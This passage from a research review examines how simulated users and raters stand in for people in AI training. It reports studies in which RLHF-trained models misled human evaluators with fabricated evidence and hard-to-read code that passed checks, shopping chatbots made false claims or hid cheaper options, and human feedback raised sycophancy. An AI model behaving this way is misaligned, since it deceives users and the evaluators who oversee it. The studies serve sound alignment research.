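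The simulator was better at identifying the best method than at estimating how much worse the others were. PPO gained about 10 points over the starting model in simulation and 11 with people. But imitating the preferred answers made almost no difference in simulation and lowered the score by 6 points with people.

The human standard was also not fully independent of the stand-ins. Dubois and colleagues dropped one crowdworker and all of that person's ratings because the worker agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. The worker was probably careless, but the same rule would also remove a careful worker with unusual tastes.

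In a separate test, people judged the models trained on simulated feedback. The PPO model trained on the noisy pool won 43% of human comparisons, no better than the starting model's 44%, although it had gained 10 points with simulated raters. A PPO model trained on the single GPT-4 rater won 50%, and one trained on human feedback won 55%. The noisy pool thus produced a worse model than the single GPT-4 rater, even though it was the better guide to which method to use.

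A simulator can rank methods well even when people see no improvement in a model trained on its feedback, which is a useful warning for anyone reading a study run wholly in simulation. Training settings did not carry over either, since the penalty for drifting from the starting model had to be ten times as strong with human feedback as with simulated feedback.

### Simulated raters in current training research

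Researchers still develop training methods this way, though they may build the rater differently. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used a large reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human ratings. For each pair of answers, the rater uses the formula given earlier for reward models to compute the probability that a person would prefer the first, then chooses the first with that probability. Its choices are therefore noisy mainly when the call is close, which probably resembles human behaviour more than AlpacaFarm's method of flipping choices at the same rate for every pair.

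Their training method collects ratings on the pairs its reward model is most uncertain about. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices.

The same simulated rater supplied the training choices and the final win rates, and no people judged the answers. Asghari and colleagues made the rater much larger than the models in training so that its choices would be too complex for those models to reproduce fully. But the choices still follow exactly the formula that the smaller reward model assumes. People disagree with one another and change their minds, which a single score per answer may not capture. The tenfold saving holds for this rater, but to test whether it holds for people, researchers would have to repeat AlpacaFarm's comparison and retrain both methods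 on human choices.

### Training that misleads human evaluators

AlpacaFarm measured which answers people preferred, but not whether those preferences were right. Wen and colleagues used tasks with known answers, so they could measure how often people approved incorrect answers. In the reading task, a model was given a passage and a question, chose between two possible answers, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

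They trained the reading model in two separate runs. One used a reward model trained on human evaluations of answers and arguments from the same kind of task. The other used a general reward model trained on choices visitors to the website Chatbot Arena made between two chatbots' answers. For the programming task, the reward was the two-test rule described earlier.

People then judged outputs from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements and had already dismissed recruits who did badly during practice, so these evaluators were probably more careful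 than typical users.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. In the first, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, roughly 100 per run, so a difference in questions does not explain how the trained model fooled people.

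The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. When the original reading model defended a wrong answer, its arguments were often contradictory or relied on fabricated evidence that made no sense. The trained model's arguments were consistent, and its fabricated evidence was better and included statistics. The original programming model's faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's faulty programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, even though those tests were not used in training. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests.

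In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded true correctness instead. The models became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, and not just training in general, helped make the errors so convincing.

### A dispute over the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) planned to build on this study but found problems in its code, and they describe those problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Carroll also worked on the therapy-chatbot study. The three doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead, though they accept that training on human approval can do so.

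Their main objection is that the models were given too little of the passages the questions were about. Neither reward model received the passage when scoring answers, so both could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. For the model in training, the code cut each passage to at most 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 89% of the shortened training passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. Training under these conditions can still make a model more persuasive, but can rarely teach it to be correct.

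Chandna and colleagues first used the general reward model to reproduce the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

This shows that the result depends heavily on the setup, but the cause is less certain than the critics suggest. They also tried the new model and prompts with the information removed again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore cannot fully explain the original pattern, although the critics attribute it entirely to them. This run also does not rule out that the model was still becoming more persuasive. If the reward rose while accuracy stayed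 near chance, its arguments might still have misled people, and the critics did not repeat the human study. Because their computing power was limited, they reran only one of the three training setups.

In a reply published with an earlier version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said they withheld the passage deliberately, to represent people who have no time to check a long article. They added that training software commonly cuts long inputs. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned either choice, and that judges in the earlier research it drew on could use other aids, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

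The critics' argument is stronger on the reading task. The human evaluators had three minutes to search the passage, while the reward models did not have it at all. A stand-in for a hurried reader should miss some errors, but these reward models had no way to catch any error that required the passage. The evaluators still made real mistakes, so the reading results show that a model trained to please a rater without the evidence can mislead people who have the evidence but little time. They don't show that RLHF with a reasonably informed rater would do the same.

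The programming result is better supported because the reward came from running the program. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The control experiment also counts against this explanation, provided it used the same length limits, because evaluators became better at judging how reliable the programs were when training rewarded true correctness.

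### Ratings before and after the outcome

Shoppers who rate a sales chatbot right after the conversation are partly rating a prediction of how the product will turn out. Even a careful shopper can get that prediction wrong, and the chatbot can influence it. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), tested whether delaying the rating until the outcome is known removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead.

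In the simulated shop, a customer chooses between three products and must have one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a TV. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, decided what to buy and said which of two shops' chatbots had given better service. In one version, it gave this feedback straight after the conversation, and in the other it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

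True utility measures how well the purchase turned out. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If two TVs with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77.

Suppose the shopper thinks there is a 30% chance that the cheapest TV has 8K. The shopper's expected utility from buying it is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the chatbot falsely says the TV has 8K and the shopper's confidence rises to 90%, the expected utility becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An immediate rating rewards the chatbot for this increase even though the TV hasn't changed, while a rating after delivery does not.

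The prompts in this experiment built in less of the result than those in the therapy experiment. None described a customer who enjoyed false claims. The prompt for satisfaction scores told the simulated customer to give 1 out of 5 for misleading information and 5 for accurate information, but the customer couldn't tell which was which.

The researchers trained small Llama models with several algorithms, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Llama-2-7B trained with DPO on immediate feedback received an average rating equivalent to 4.9 out of 5, but its average true utility was −0.51. With hindsight feedback, true utility rose to 0.18. It also became positive when a copy of the assistant's own model simulated the outcomes.

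The chatbot trained with hindsight still misled customers in some conversations. In one, a simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two had them, priced at $770 and $950. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 dishwasher and called it the only suitable option. The customer later learned that this dishwasher had the right racks, but not that a cheaper one did too. The booking chatbot had got around its filter in a similar way.

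### The test with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight. Each person had one scenario and one requirement, and rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the regret rate was calculated from their choices.

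| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback led people to much worse purchases, and they did not notice until they learned the outcome. No simulation could have established this, because simulated shoppers might believe claims that people would question.

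But the first row makes it less clear why the chatbot became misleading, because people rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome. With about 100 people per chatbot and a standard deviation of about 1, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. These shoppers did not penalise the misleading chatbot, but they did not clearly reward it either, so training on their immediate ratings might have produced a weaker push towards false claims than training on the simulated ones, or no push at all. The simulated customers also seem to have rated more generously. They gave the similarly trained Llama-2 model an average of 4.9, while people gave the Llama-3 version 3.74, though the difference between the models may explain some of this.

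The design made it hard for people to become suspicious. They could only ask about the required feature, ask about the price or make a decision, so they couldn't ask "Are you sure?" or request the full specifications. The study also used only ten scenarios, and the researchers had generated the chatbot's replies in advance. Everyone who asked the same chatbot the same question in a given scenario read the same reply, so 100 people saw variations on ten conversations. The very small p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for true utility, are good evidence that other people would react similarly to these conversations, but weaker evidence of how people would react to other products and replies.

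### Checking the simulated shopper

Liang and colleagues compared their stand-in, Llama-3.1-70B, directly with people, which many simulation studies don't do. For each of ten scenarios from the training data, they had 30 people talk to two shops' chatbots, decide what to buy and say which shop they preferred. The model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time.

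Ten scenarios is a small sample. A stand-in that agreed with the majority in only 74% of scenarios would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. Comparing against the majority also hides how divided people were. If 16 of the 30 people preferred one shop, a stand-in that always chose that shop would match the majority perfectly, although nearly half of the people would have given the opposite feedback.

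The 95% figure partly reflects how easy the decisions were. If a customer must have 8K, wants a low price, and believes a chatbot's claim that option C is the cheapest one with 8K, they have little left to decide. It is harder to know how often people believe such a claim after training has made false claims more common. The check used scenarios from the data the chatbots would later be trained on, so it could not show whether the stand-in still matched people once training had changed the replies. The researchers also did not report a similar check for ratings given after the outcome.

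### People as testers but not as trainers

A policy that earns more approval from a stand-in may be exploiting a weakness that people share or one that only the stand-in has. Testing the finished model on people can show which. The programs that passed the students' own tests exploited a shared weakness. By contrast, AlpacaFarm's noisy pool gave higher marks to a model that people liked no better than before, and Suh and colleagues' prompted simulator did much the same.

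Testing a model on people does not show that human feedback would have produced the same model. Feedback acts on each small change during training, so a model may never reach a behaviour that people would approve of. Wen and colleagues have stronger evidence, because their evaluators approved of the trained models more often than the original ones, so feedback from those people would have favoured the misleading models over the originals. The evaluators might have approved even more often of a model that had learned to be correct, but the experiment could not test this because it did not include people in training.

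People also change with experience. Each shopper in the RLHS study made only one purchase, and no evaluator in Wen and colleagues' study saw the same question twice. A real customer who has returned a TV may distrust the next recommendation, and would then give low ratings to false claims they had missed before. But ordinary users get no bonus for catching errors and may check less than paid evaluators do.

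AlpacaFarm trained some models on new human feedback, collected in a single batch of 10,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. People did not rate the policy's answers as it changed during training, and the study did not measure whether the policy misled them.

The shopping task would be a good place to fill this gap, because a bad imaginary purchase harms nobody. Liang and colleagues trained on 10,000 simulated comparisons and paid participants $1.10 for a session of about five minutes. At that rate, paying people to make the comparisons instead would cost about $11,000, and somewhat more if they rated new replies after each round of training.

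## How faithfully personas reproduce survey answers and interviews

The simulated customers in the shopping experiment had easy decisions and needed little personality. People vary more in how they respond to flattery and manipulation, so experiments on these depend more on the persona.

Researchers usually check a persona with surveys. They build the persona from a real person's details, ask the model questions that the person has already answered, and compare the answers. They have tested personas containing anything from a surname to a two-hour interview, and some have also trained models to play people better.

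### Demographic labels

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of participants in American election surveys, with details such as race, gender, age, ideology and party. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how each person had voted. The researchers called these simulated respondents a silicon sample. Because the surveys are representative, the sample reflects the population's mix of people even if GPT-3's training text does not.

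Argyle and colleagues claimed that GPT-3 could reproduce the patterns of groups, not simulate a particular person. For 2016, it predicted a Republican vote share of 43.2%, compared with 47.7% among the survey participants. Across three elections, its predictions matched 85% to 89% of participants' reported votes. But the descriptions it was given included party identification, which nearly determines many voters' choices. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans and only 53%, close to chance, for independents in 2020.

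In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) replicated four experiments instead of surveys. Their personas contained only a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Olson". In one experiment, the simulated participant accepted or rejected an offered share of some money. In another, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, an experimenter told the participant to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks. The researchers changed the details of most of the experiments so that the models could not simply recite published results. The largest model reproduced the known findings in three of the four.

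The fourth experiment asked general knowledge questions. People's guesses vary widely, but most participants simulated by the newer models gave exactly correct answers, even to obscure questions such as the melting point of aluminium (660°C). Older models did not show this pattern. Aher and colleagues call it a hyper-accuracy distortion and suggest that training models to be truthful may have caused it.

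In a study of deception, a real user might believe and reward an invented melting point, but a simulated user who knows the right figure would not. Because of this distortion, the simulation would underestimate how well the deception works.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

A persona should at least predict a person's answers better than a table of what similar people usually say. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared personas run on four models from the Claude and Llama families with such a table, which gave the most common answer among real people with each combination of demographic labels.

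On questions about American attitudes, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. The best model did no better, and a simple regression reached 62.2%. On questions about values in 63 countries, many with ten-point scales, the table predicted 38.8% correctly and the models predicted between 17% and 28%. The models did much better at reproducing the overall spread of answers, especially when the researchers asked for the probability of each answer.

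The models' answers also depended far too much on group membership. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers, so the simulated data make trust in banks look sharply polarised.

Part of this exaggeration could come from asking for a single best guess. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals agree with a statement. A predictor given only a person's politics is most accurate if it always answers "agree" for conservatives and "disagree" for liberals. It is right 55% of the time, but it turns a 10-point difference between the groups into a 100-point one.

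That cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also exaggerated when they gave probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misidentified the group with the most extreme view in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Larger models did not exaggerate less, and Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison in which 48% of the statistical relationships in simulated data differed significantly from those in human data, and about a third of the differing relationships ran in the opposite direction.

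More detailed labels do not solve the problem. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built personas for 14,000 Europeans that also described their personal values. Across 15 attitude questions, the persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the human ones. The simulated answers correlated with the matching person's answers at only 0.26 to 0.28, compared with 0.44 for a statistical estimate of the average answer among people with the same profile. Asking the model again did not restore the missing variety, since its repeated answers varied only 12% as much as the answers of people with the same profile.

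If a model exaggerates the differences between personas in the same way when it writes users' messages, vulnerable users will be easier to recognise in simulation than in real life. An experiment like the therapy one could then overestimate how well a chatbot can target them.

### Written profiles

Researchers often ask a language model to expand the labels into a fuller character, as Claude did for the therapy users. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared plain labels with three such profiles: a biography, a description of the person's general attitude to security and privacy, and a description tailored to each test's topic. Across 30 tests based on 15 human studies, the twelve models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100.

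The type of profile hardly changed the overall average, but tailored profiles scored highest on tests of behaviour and lowest on tests of attitudes. One question asked whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. With tailored profiles, 754 of 759 simulated people gave the most careful answer. With general profiles, 461 did, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

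Even the best average score for behaviour, 58.6, was poor. Most of the behaviour tests compare how often people do something under two conditions, and a simulation that shows no difference scores 50. The formula also rewards large effects regardless of the size of the human effect. To score above 95, a simulation must make the behaviour more than 60 times as common in one condition as in the other, which would usually grossly exaggerate the human effect.

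In one of the original studies, people disclosed more sensitive information when they had explicit control over which answers would be published. With some combinations of model and profile, simulated participants disclosed less when they had that control.

In another study, people disclosed more on a casual-looking quiz than on a professional-looking survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced this when given only demographic labels. With tailored profiles, it disclosed only about a fiftieth as often on the quiz as on the survey, because the profiles made the simulated people suspicious of unknown websites. The model and the test were the same, so the profiles alone reversed the result. Gameable users in the therapy experiment also had tailored profiles.

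### Interviews and the retest baseline

These biographies were invented, but Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected real ones from 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life story and views on social issues. Participants also wrote a short profile of themselves, completed surveys and took part in economic games and experiments. In the latest version of the study, from 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 received some or all of a participant's material and answered questions as that person.

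The main test was the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When the personas included survey answers, the researchers withheld the questions they were testing and removed test questions that overlapped substantially with other survey questions or with the interview. Participants retook the survey two weeks later and gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Normalised accuracy is a simulation's accuracy divided by this figure.

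| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Progress from the most common answer to the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written profile | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic labels | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
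| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Normalised accuracy accounts for people's inconsistency, but it can make a weak simulation look good. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. The last column counts that guess as zero. On that scale, demographic labels and self-written profiles added almost nothing, while an interview covered half the distance to a perfect score. An earlier version of the study reported that interview-based simulations were 85% accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was normalised, and that simulations based only on demographics scored about 70% on the same scale.

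Normalised accuracy can exceed 100%, so a score of 100% does not mean that a simulation is perfect. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. If asked twice, they will give the same answer both times 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always gives their usual answer will be right 90% of the time. Its normalised accuracy would be about 110% (90/82).

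Interviews made the simulations more individual. With demographic labels, the model's answers matched the person's own 61% of the time and those of a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, 75% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, they matched the person's own 73% of the time and the generic simulation's 64% of the time. The spread of answers also rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread, and the exaggerated link between ideology and other attitudes shrank by more than half.

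When the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and clues to the answers to another four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

Other studies with rich personal data have had less success. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their simulated counterparts across 19 studies. According to Suchecki and Florès, the correlation between a person's answers and their counterpart's averaged only about 0.2. The studies covered a wide range of topics, and some were new or unpublished. The General Social Survey may be a relatively easy test because much of it covers subjects that also come up in an interview about someone's life and opinions.

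### Training on human answers

Researchers can also train the model on how other people answered, rather than only describing a person in the prompt. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, this way and tested it on people it had not seen. When the model had a person's interview and survey answers, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. With only demographic labels, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2%, so training did not make up for having less information about the person. A conventional statistical model that used demographics and other survey answers reached 72.6%.

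Predicting how groups will answer requires less detailed data than predicting how individuals will. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator trained without interviews or individual records. The simulator got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude Opus 5 reached 82.9% when given a few examples.

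Survey answers are short and fixed, but simulated users have to write their own messages. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to respond to news, books, personal problems and chatbots as particular people had. The model first described the person's likely state of mind, including their beliefs, goals and emotions. Part of the reward depended on how well a judge model thought this description fitted what the person had written, and another part on how well the model's own response matched the real one.

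HumanLM scored 16.3% higher than the best alternatives but still averaged only 13.2 out of 100. In conversations with chatbots, the setting most relevant to alignment experiments, it scored 6.1, although the researchers had no profiles of those users. Models trained to imitate real responses word for word did worst. They copied people's tone well but often expressed the opposite opinion.

That finding complicates the earlier result from Suh and colleagues, in which a simulator trained on real users' messages produced a better assistant. Realistic phrasing can make a simulator useful for training an assistant even if the simulator predicts people's opinions poorly, but a simulated rater has to get those opinions right.

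Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to respond to a Reddit post and then compare their own response with three simulated ones. HumanLM's response was the most similar for 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model's. Chance would give about 33%.

### Training for consistency

Language models often fall out of character in long conversations. When one plays a depressed patient, a few kind words may make it cheerful. Simulated students are also easily persuaded to switch to a learning style that is easier to teach. A chatbot trained on such users could earn rewards for therapy or teaching that would not work on real patients or students.

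*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured three kinds of consistency: whether each message fits the persona, whether it contradicts earlier messages, and whether the character's beliefs stay the same when a judge model checks them with questions. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play patients, students and conversation partners, rewarding messages that fitted the persona. Consistency with the persona rose by 37.6% for patients, 20.6% for students and 58.5% for conversation partners.

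Human raters checked whether the messages were consistent, but Abdulhai and colleagues did not compare the simulated patients and students with real ones, so the study does not show that the simulations became more accurate. Some gain in accuracy is plausible, because a patient who stays depressed after a single kind message is more believable than one who is instantly cured.

This training could also make simulated people less realistic, because real people change their minds and the researchers acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes. In surveys, personas already determine simulated answers too strongly, and training a model to follow its persona more closely could make this worse. The risk is greatest in studies of persuasion, where a character trained not to change will make a manipulative chatbot look less effective than it is. HumanLM's reward avoids this problem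 in principle, because it depends on what real people wrote, including any changes of mind, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether their simulated people change their views when the real people do.

### From answers to reactions

Two people can give identical survey answers even though one warms to praise and the other grows suspicious of it. A persona built from those answers would be the same for both, so the model's own tendencies would determine how it reacts. Models tend to be agreeable and have broad knowledge, both of which affect how a simulated user responds to flattery or false claims. Testing the persona with a survey would not reveal this problem, because the questions don't flatter or pressure anyone.

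In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and survey answers raised accuracy on the General Social Survey by 12 points but did not improve predictions of behaviour in economic games. Participants in the games decided how much money to keep, share or risk, with real payments at stake. The average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographic labels and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Simulated players also made more money-maximising choices than people did. The researchers suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves but not how they act when something is at stake. The same probably applies to how people respond to flattery, since few would describe themselves as easily flattered.

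The same study included five experiments that compared two conditions, which is closer to what a study of flattery needs. The simulations predicted well which experiments would have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92 for the richest personas. But they overestimated the effects, typically by a factor of 8.2 with demographic labels and 4.9 with interviews and survey answers.

These effects are measured relative to the spread of answers, so a simulation with too little spread will exaggerate them even if it gets the difference between conditions right. But a spread 70% as wide as the human one, as in the survey, would make an effect only about 1.4 times as large, which could not explain most of this error. In the experiment where people showed almost no effect, simulations that used demographic labels showed a significant effect in one direction, and those that used survey answers showed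 a significant effect in the other. Only the simulations that used interviews showed no significant effect, as people did.

Ordinary behaviour is also hard to predict. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, used 45 tasks from commercial tests in which 3,431 people had chosen where to click first on a website, app or diagram. They gave the same tasks to GPT models. The simulated clicks differed significantly from the human ones in 53% of tasks, and adding more specific personas or step-by-step reasoning did not meaningfully help. With large samples, small differences can be statistically significant, so this percentage does not show how serious the errors were.

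A prompt that improves a persona's survey answers can make its behaviour less realistic, since people tend to express more idealistic views about privacy than they act on. When Li and colleagues told models to weigh convenience and benefits against risk, behaviour scores rose by 3.1 points on average, but attitude scores fell by 1.9. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should check claims about behaviour against observed behaviour. For flattery or pressure, researchers would expose the person and the persona to the same treatment and compare how much each changes.

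## The same experiment run with people and with their simulated counterparts

Three large studies from 2026 put people and their simulated counterparts through the same procedure with the same assistants. One study used general conversation and two used customer service.

### Bringing back 530 people

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, built on an earlier dataset called PRISM. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had described themselves and their values, written a few sentences about how an AI should behave, and rated chatbots' answers. Two years later, 530 of them, born in 52 countries, returned to compare four assistants:

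- a base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as Meta released it;
- a pooled model, made by fine-tuning the base model with DPO on ratings from all the PRISM participants together;
- a personalised model, trained on the same ratings but with a small set of learned numbers for each person, which adjust its replies to that person's taste;
- a prompted model, which was an ordinary Llama model with a written description of the person in its instructions.

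Each participant completed four rounds of conversation with four assistants, without knowing which was which. One round was about anything they liked, and the other three were about their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing, respectively. In each round, they sent all four assistants the same opening message, chatted with them side by side for at least two minutes, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100.

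People preferred the two fine-tuned models. On average, they rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the base model and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. They rated the prompted model 3.6 points below the base model, largely because its replies were shorter.

### Training on real ratings increased sycophancy

In PRISM-X, people both supplied the training ratings and judged the trained models, so the study can help show whether ordinary human feedback makes a model more sycophantic.

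Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend rather than a tool. Their replies were also longer and more specific.

People rewarded all of these traits. When length and the other traits were equal, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher. Sycophancy rose by 0.50 points, so it accounts for about 1.1 of the roughly 7 points by which the fine-tuned models beat the other two on average. By the same method, greater specificity accounts for about 2.2 points and extra length for about 1.9.

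This calculation is rough because nobody varied sycophancy on its own. A conversation that is going well might both raise the rating and draw warmer replies from the assistant. Two other human studies avoid this problem by setting the assistant's style directly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that its advice was the most useful. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated an objective assistant lower on respect than an ordinary assistant or either of two sycophantic ones.

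Feedback from real people therefore makes models more sycophantic, though the effect in PRISM-X was small. Kirk and colleagues trained on a single batch of ratings, mostly from everyday conversations, whereas the therapy experiment trained in repeated rounds.

### A simulated counterpart for each person

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, their description of their values, and what they had written about how an AI should behave.

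The experiment had two main conditions. In the judgement condition, GPT-4o simulated only the rater, reading the person's four conversations from a round and ranking the assistants. In the dynamic condition, it simulated both the user and the rater. It received only the topic, held its own conversations with the same four assistants, and then ranked them.

In both conditions, the simulated rankings came close to the overall human ranking. Kirk and colleagues used a statistical model to turn each group's rankings into a strength score for each assistant. The human and simulated scores correlated at 0.99 in the judgement condition and 0.98 in the dynamic condition. The dynamic condition ranked all four assistants in the same order as people did, while the judgement condition swapped the top two, which people had rated only 1.5 points apart.

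These correlations are based on only four assistants, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Even so, a research team choosing among these assistants would have made nearly the same choice with simulated users as with people.

### Predicting one person's ranking

Kirk and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o predicted individuals by comparing its ranking with the person's own in each round, using Kendall's tau. The four assistants form six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by six.

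Suppose a person ranks the assistants A, B, C, D and the stand-in ranks them B, A, C, D. They agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only about A and B, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0.

| Ranking compared with the person's own | Average tau | Pairs in agreement, out of 6 | Favourite correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
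| Random order | 0 | 3.0 | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, dynamic condition | 0.11 | 3.3 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, judgement condition | 0.22 | 3.7 | 40.1% |
| The person's own 0–100 ratings | 0.57 | 4.7 | 68.8% |

The last row shows how consistent people were, since each person ranked and rated the same four conversations within minutes. GPT-4o fell far short of that level in both conditions.

Random order is too easy a standard, because a rule that gives everyone the overall human ranking would beat it while ignoring individual differences. Judging from how often people ranked each assistant first, this rule would identify the favourite about a third of the time and have a tau of about 0.22, or about 0.14 if estimated from the ratings. GPT-4o did no better than this rule in the dynamic condition, so its personas added nothing useful about individual taste. It did better in the judgement condition, at least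 at picking the favourite, but there it could read what the person had written to each assistant.

Individual taste may be hard to predict here by any method. The personalised model learned from each person's past ratings, yet it scored only 1.5 points higher than the pooled model.

The overall ranking could still be correct because people tended to prefer longer and more specific replies, and so did the simulated users, regardless of whom they were meant to represent.

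### A preference for whatever comes first

GPT-4o's rankings also depended heavily on the order in which it read the conversations. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so each position should have ranked first 25% of the time.

| | Ranked the first assistant best | Ranked the last assistant best |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, judgement condition | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, dynamic condition | 44.9% | 7.2% |

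Both people and GPT-4o showed position bias, a tendency to favor an option because of where it appears. People slightly preferred the assistant on the far right of the screen. GPT-4o in the dynamic condition ranked the first assistant best six times as often as the last, even though its prompt had told it not to let the order influence the ranking.

Because the order was random, each assistant benefited from the first position about equally often, so the effect did little to distort the overall ranking. It reduced the accuracy of individual predictions more, since an assistant's position has nothing to do with a person's taste. Averaging several rankings of the same conversations in different orders would probably have improved those predictions.

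In a training experiment, randomising the order of the answers turns position bias into noise, much like the coin flips in AlpacaFarm. A fixed order makes the bias a systematic error. If the new model's answer always came first, a rater that favours the first answer could report an improvement when nothing had changed. The bias may be smaller when the rater compares two short answers instead of four whole conversations.

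### Similar tastes, different users

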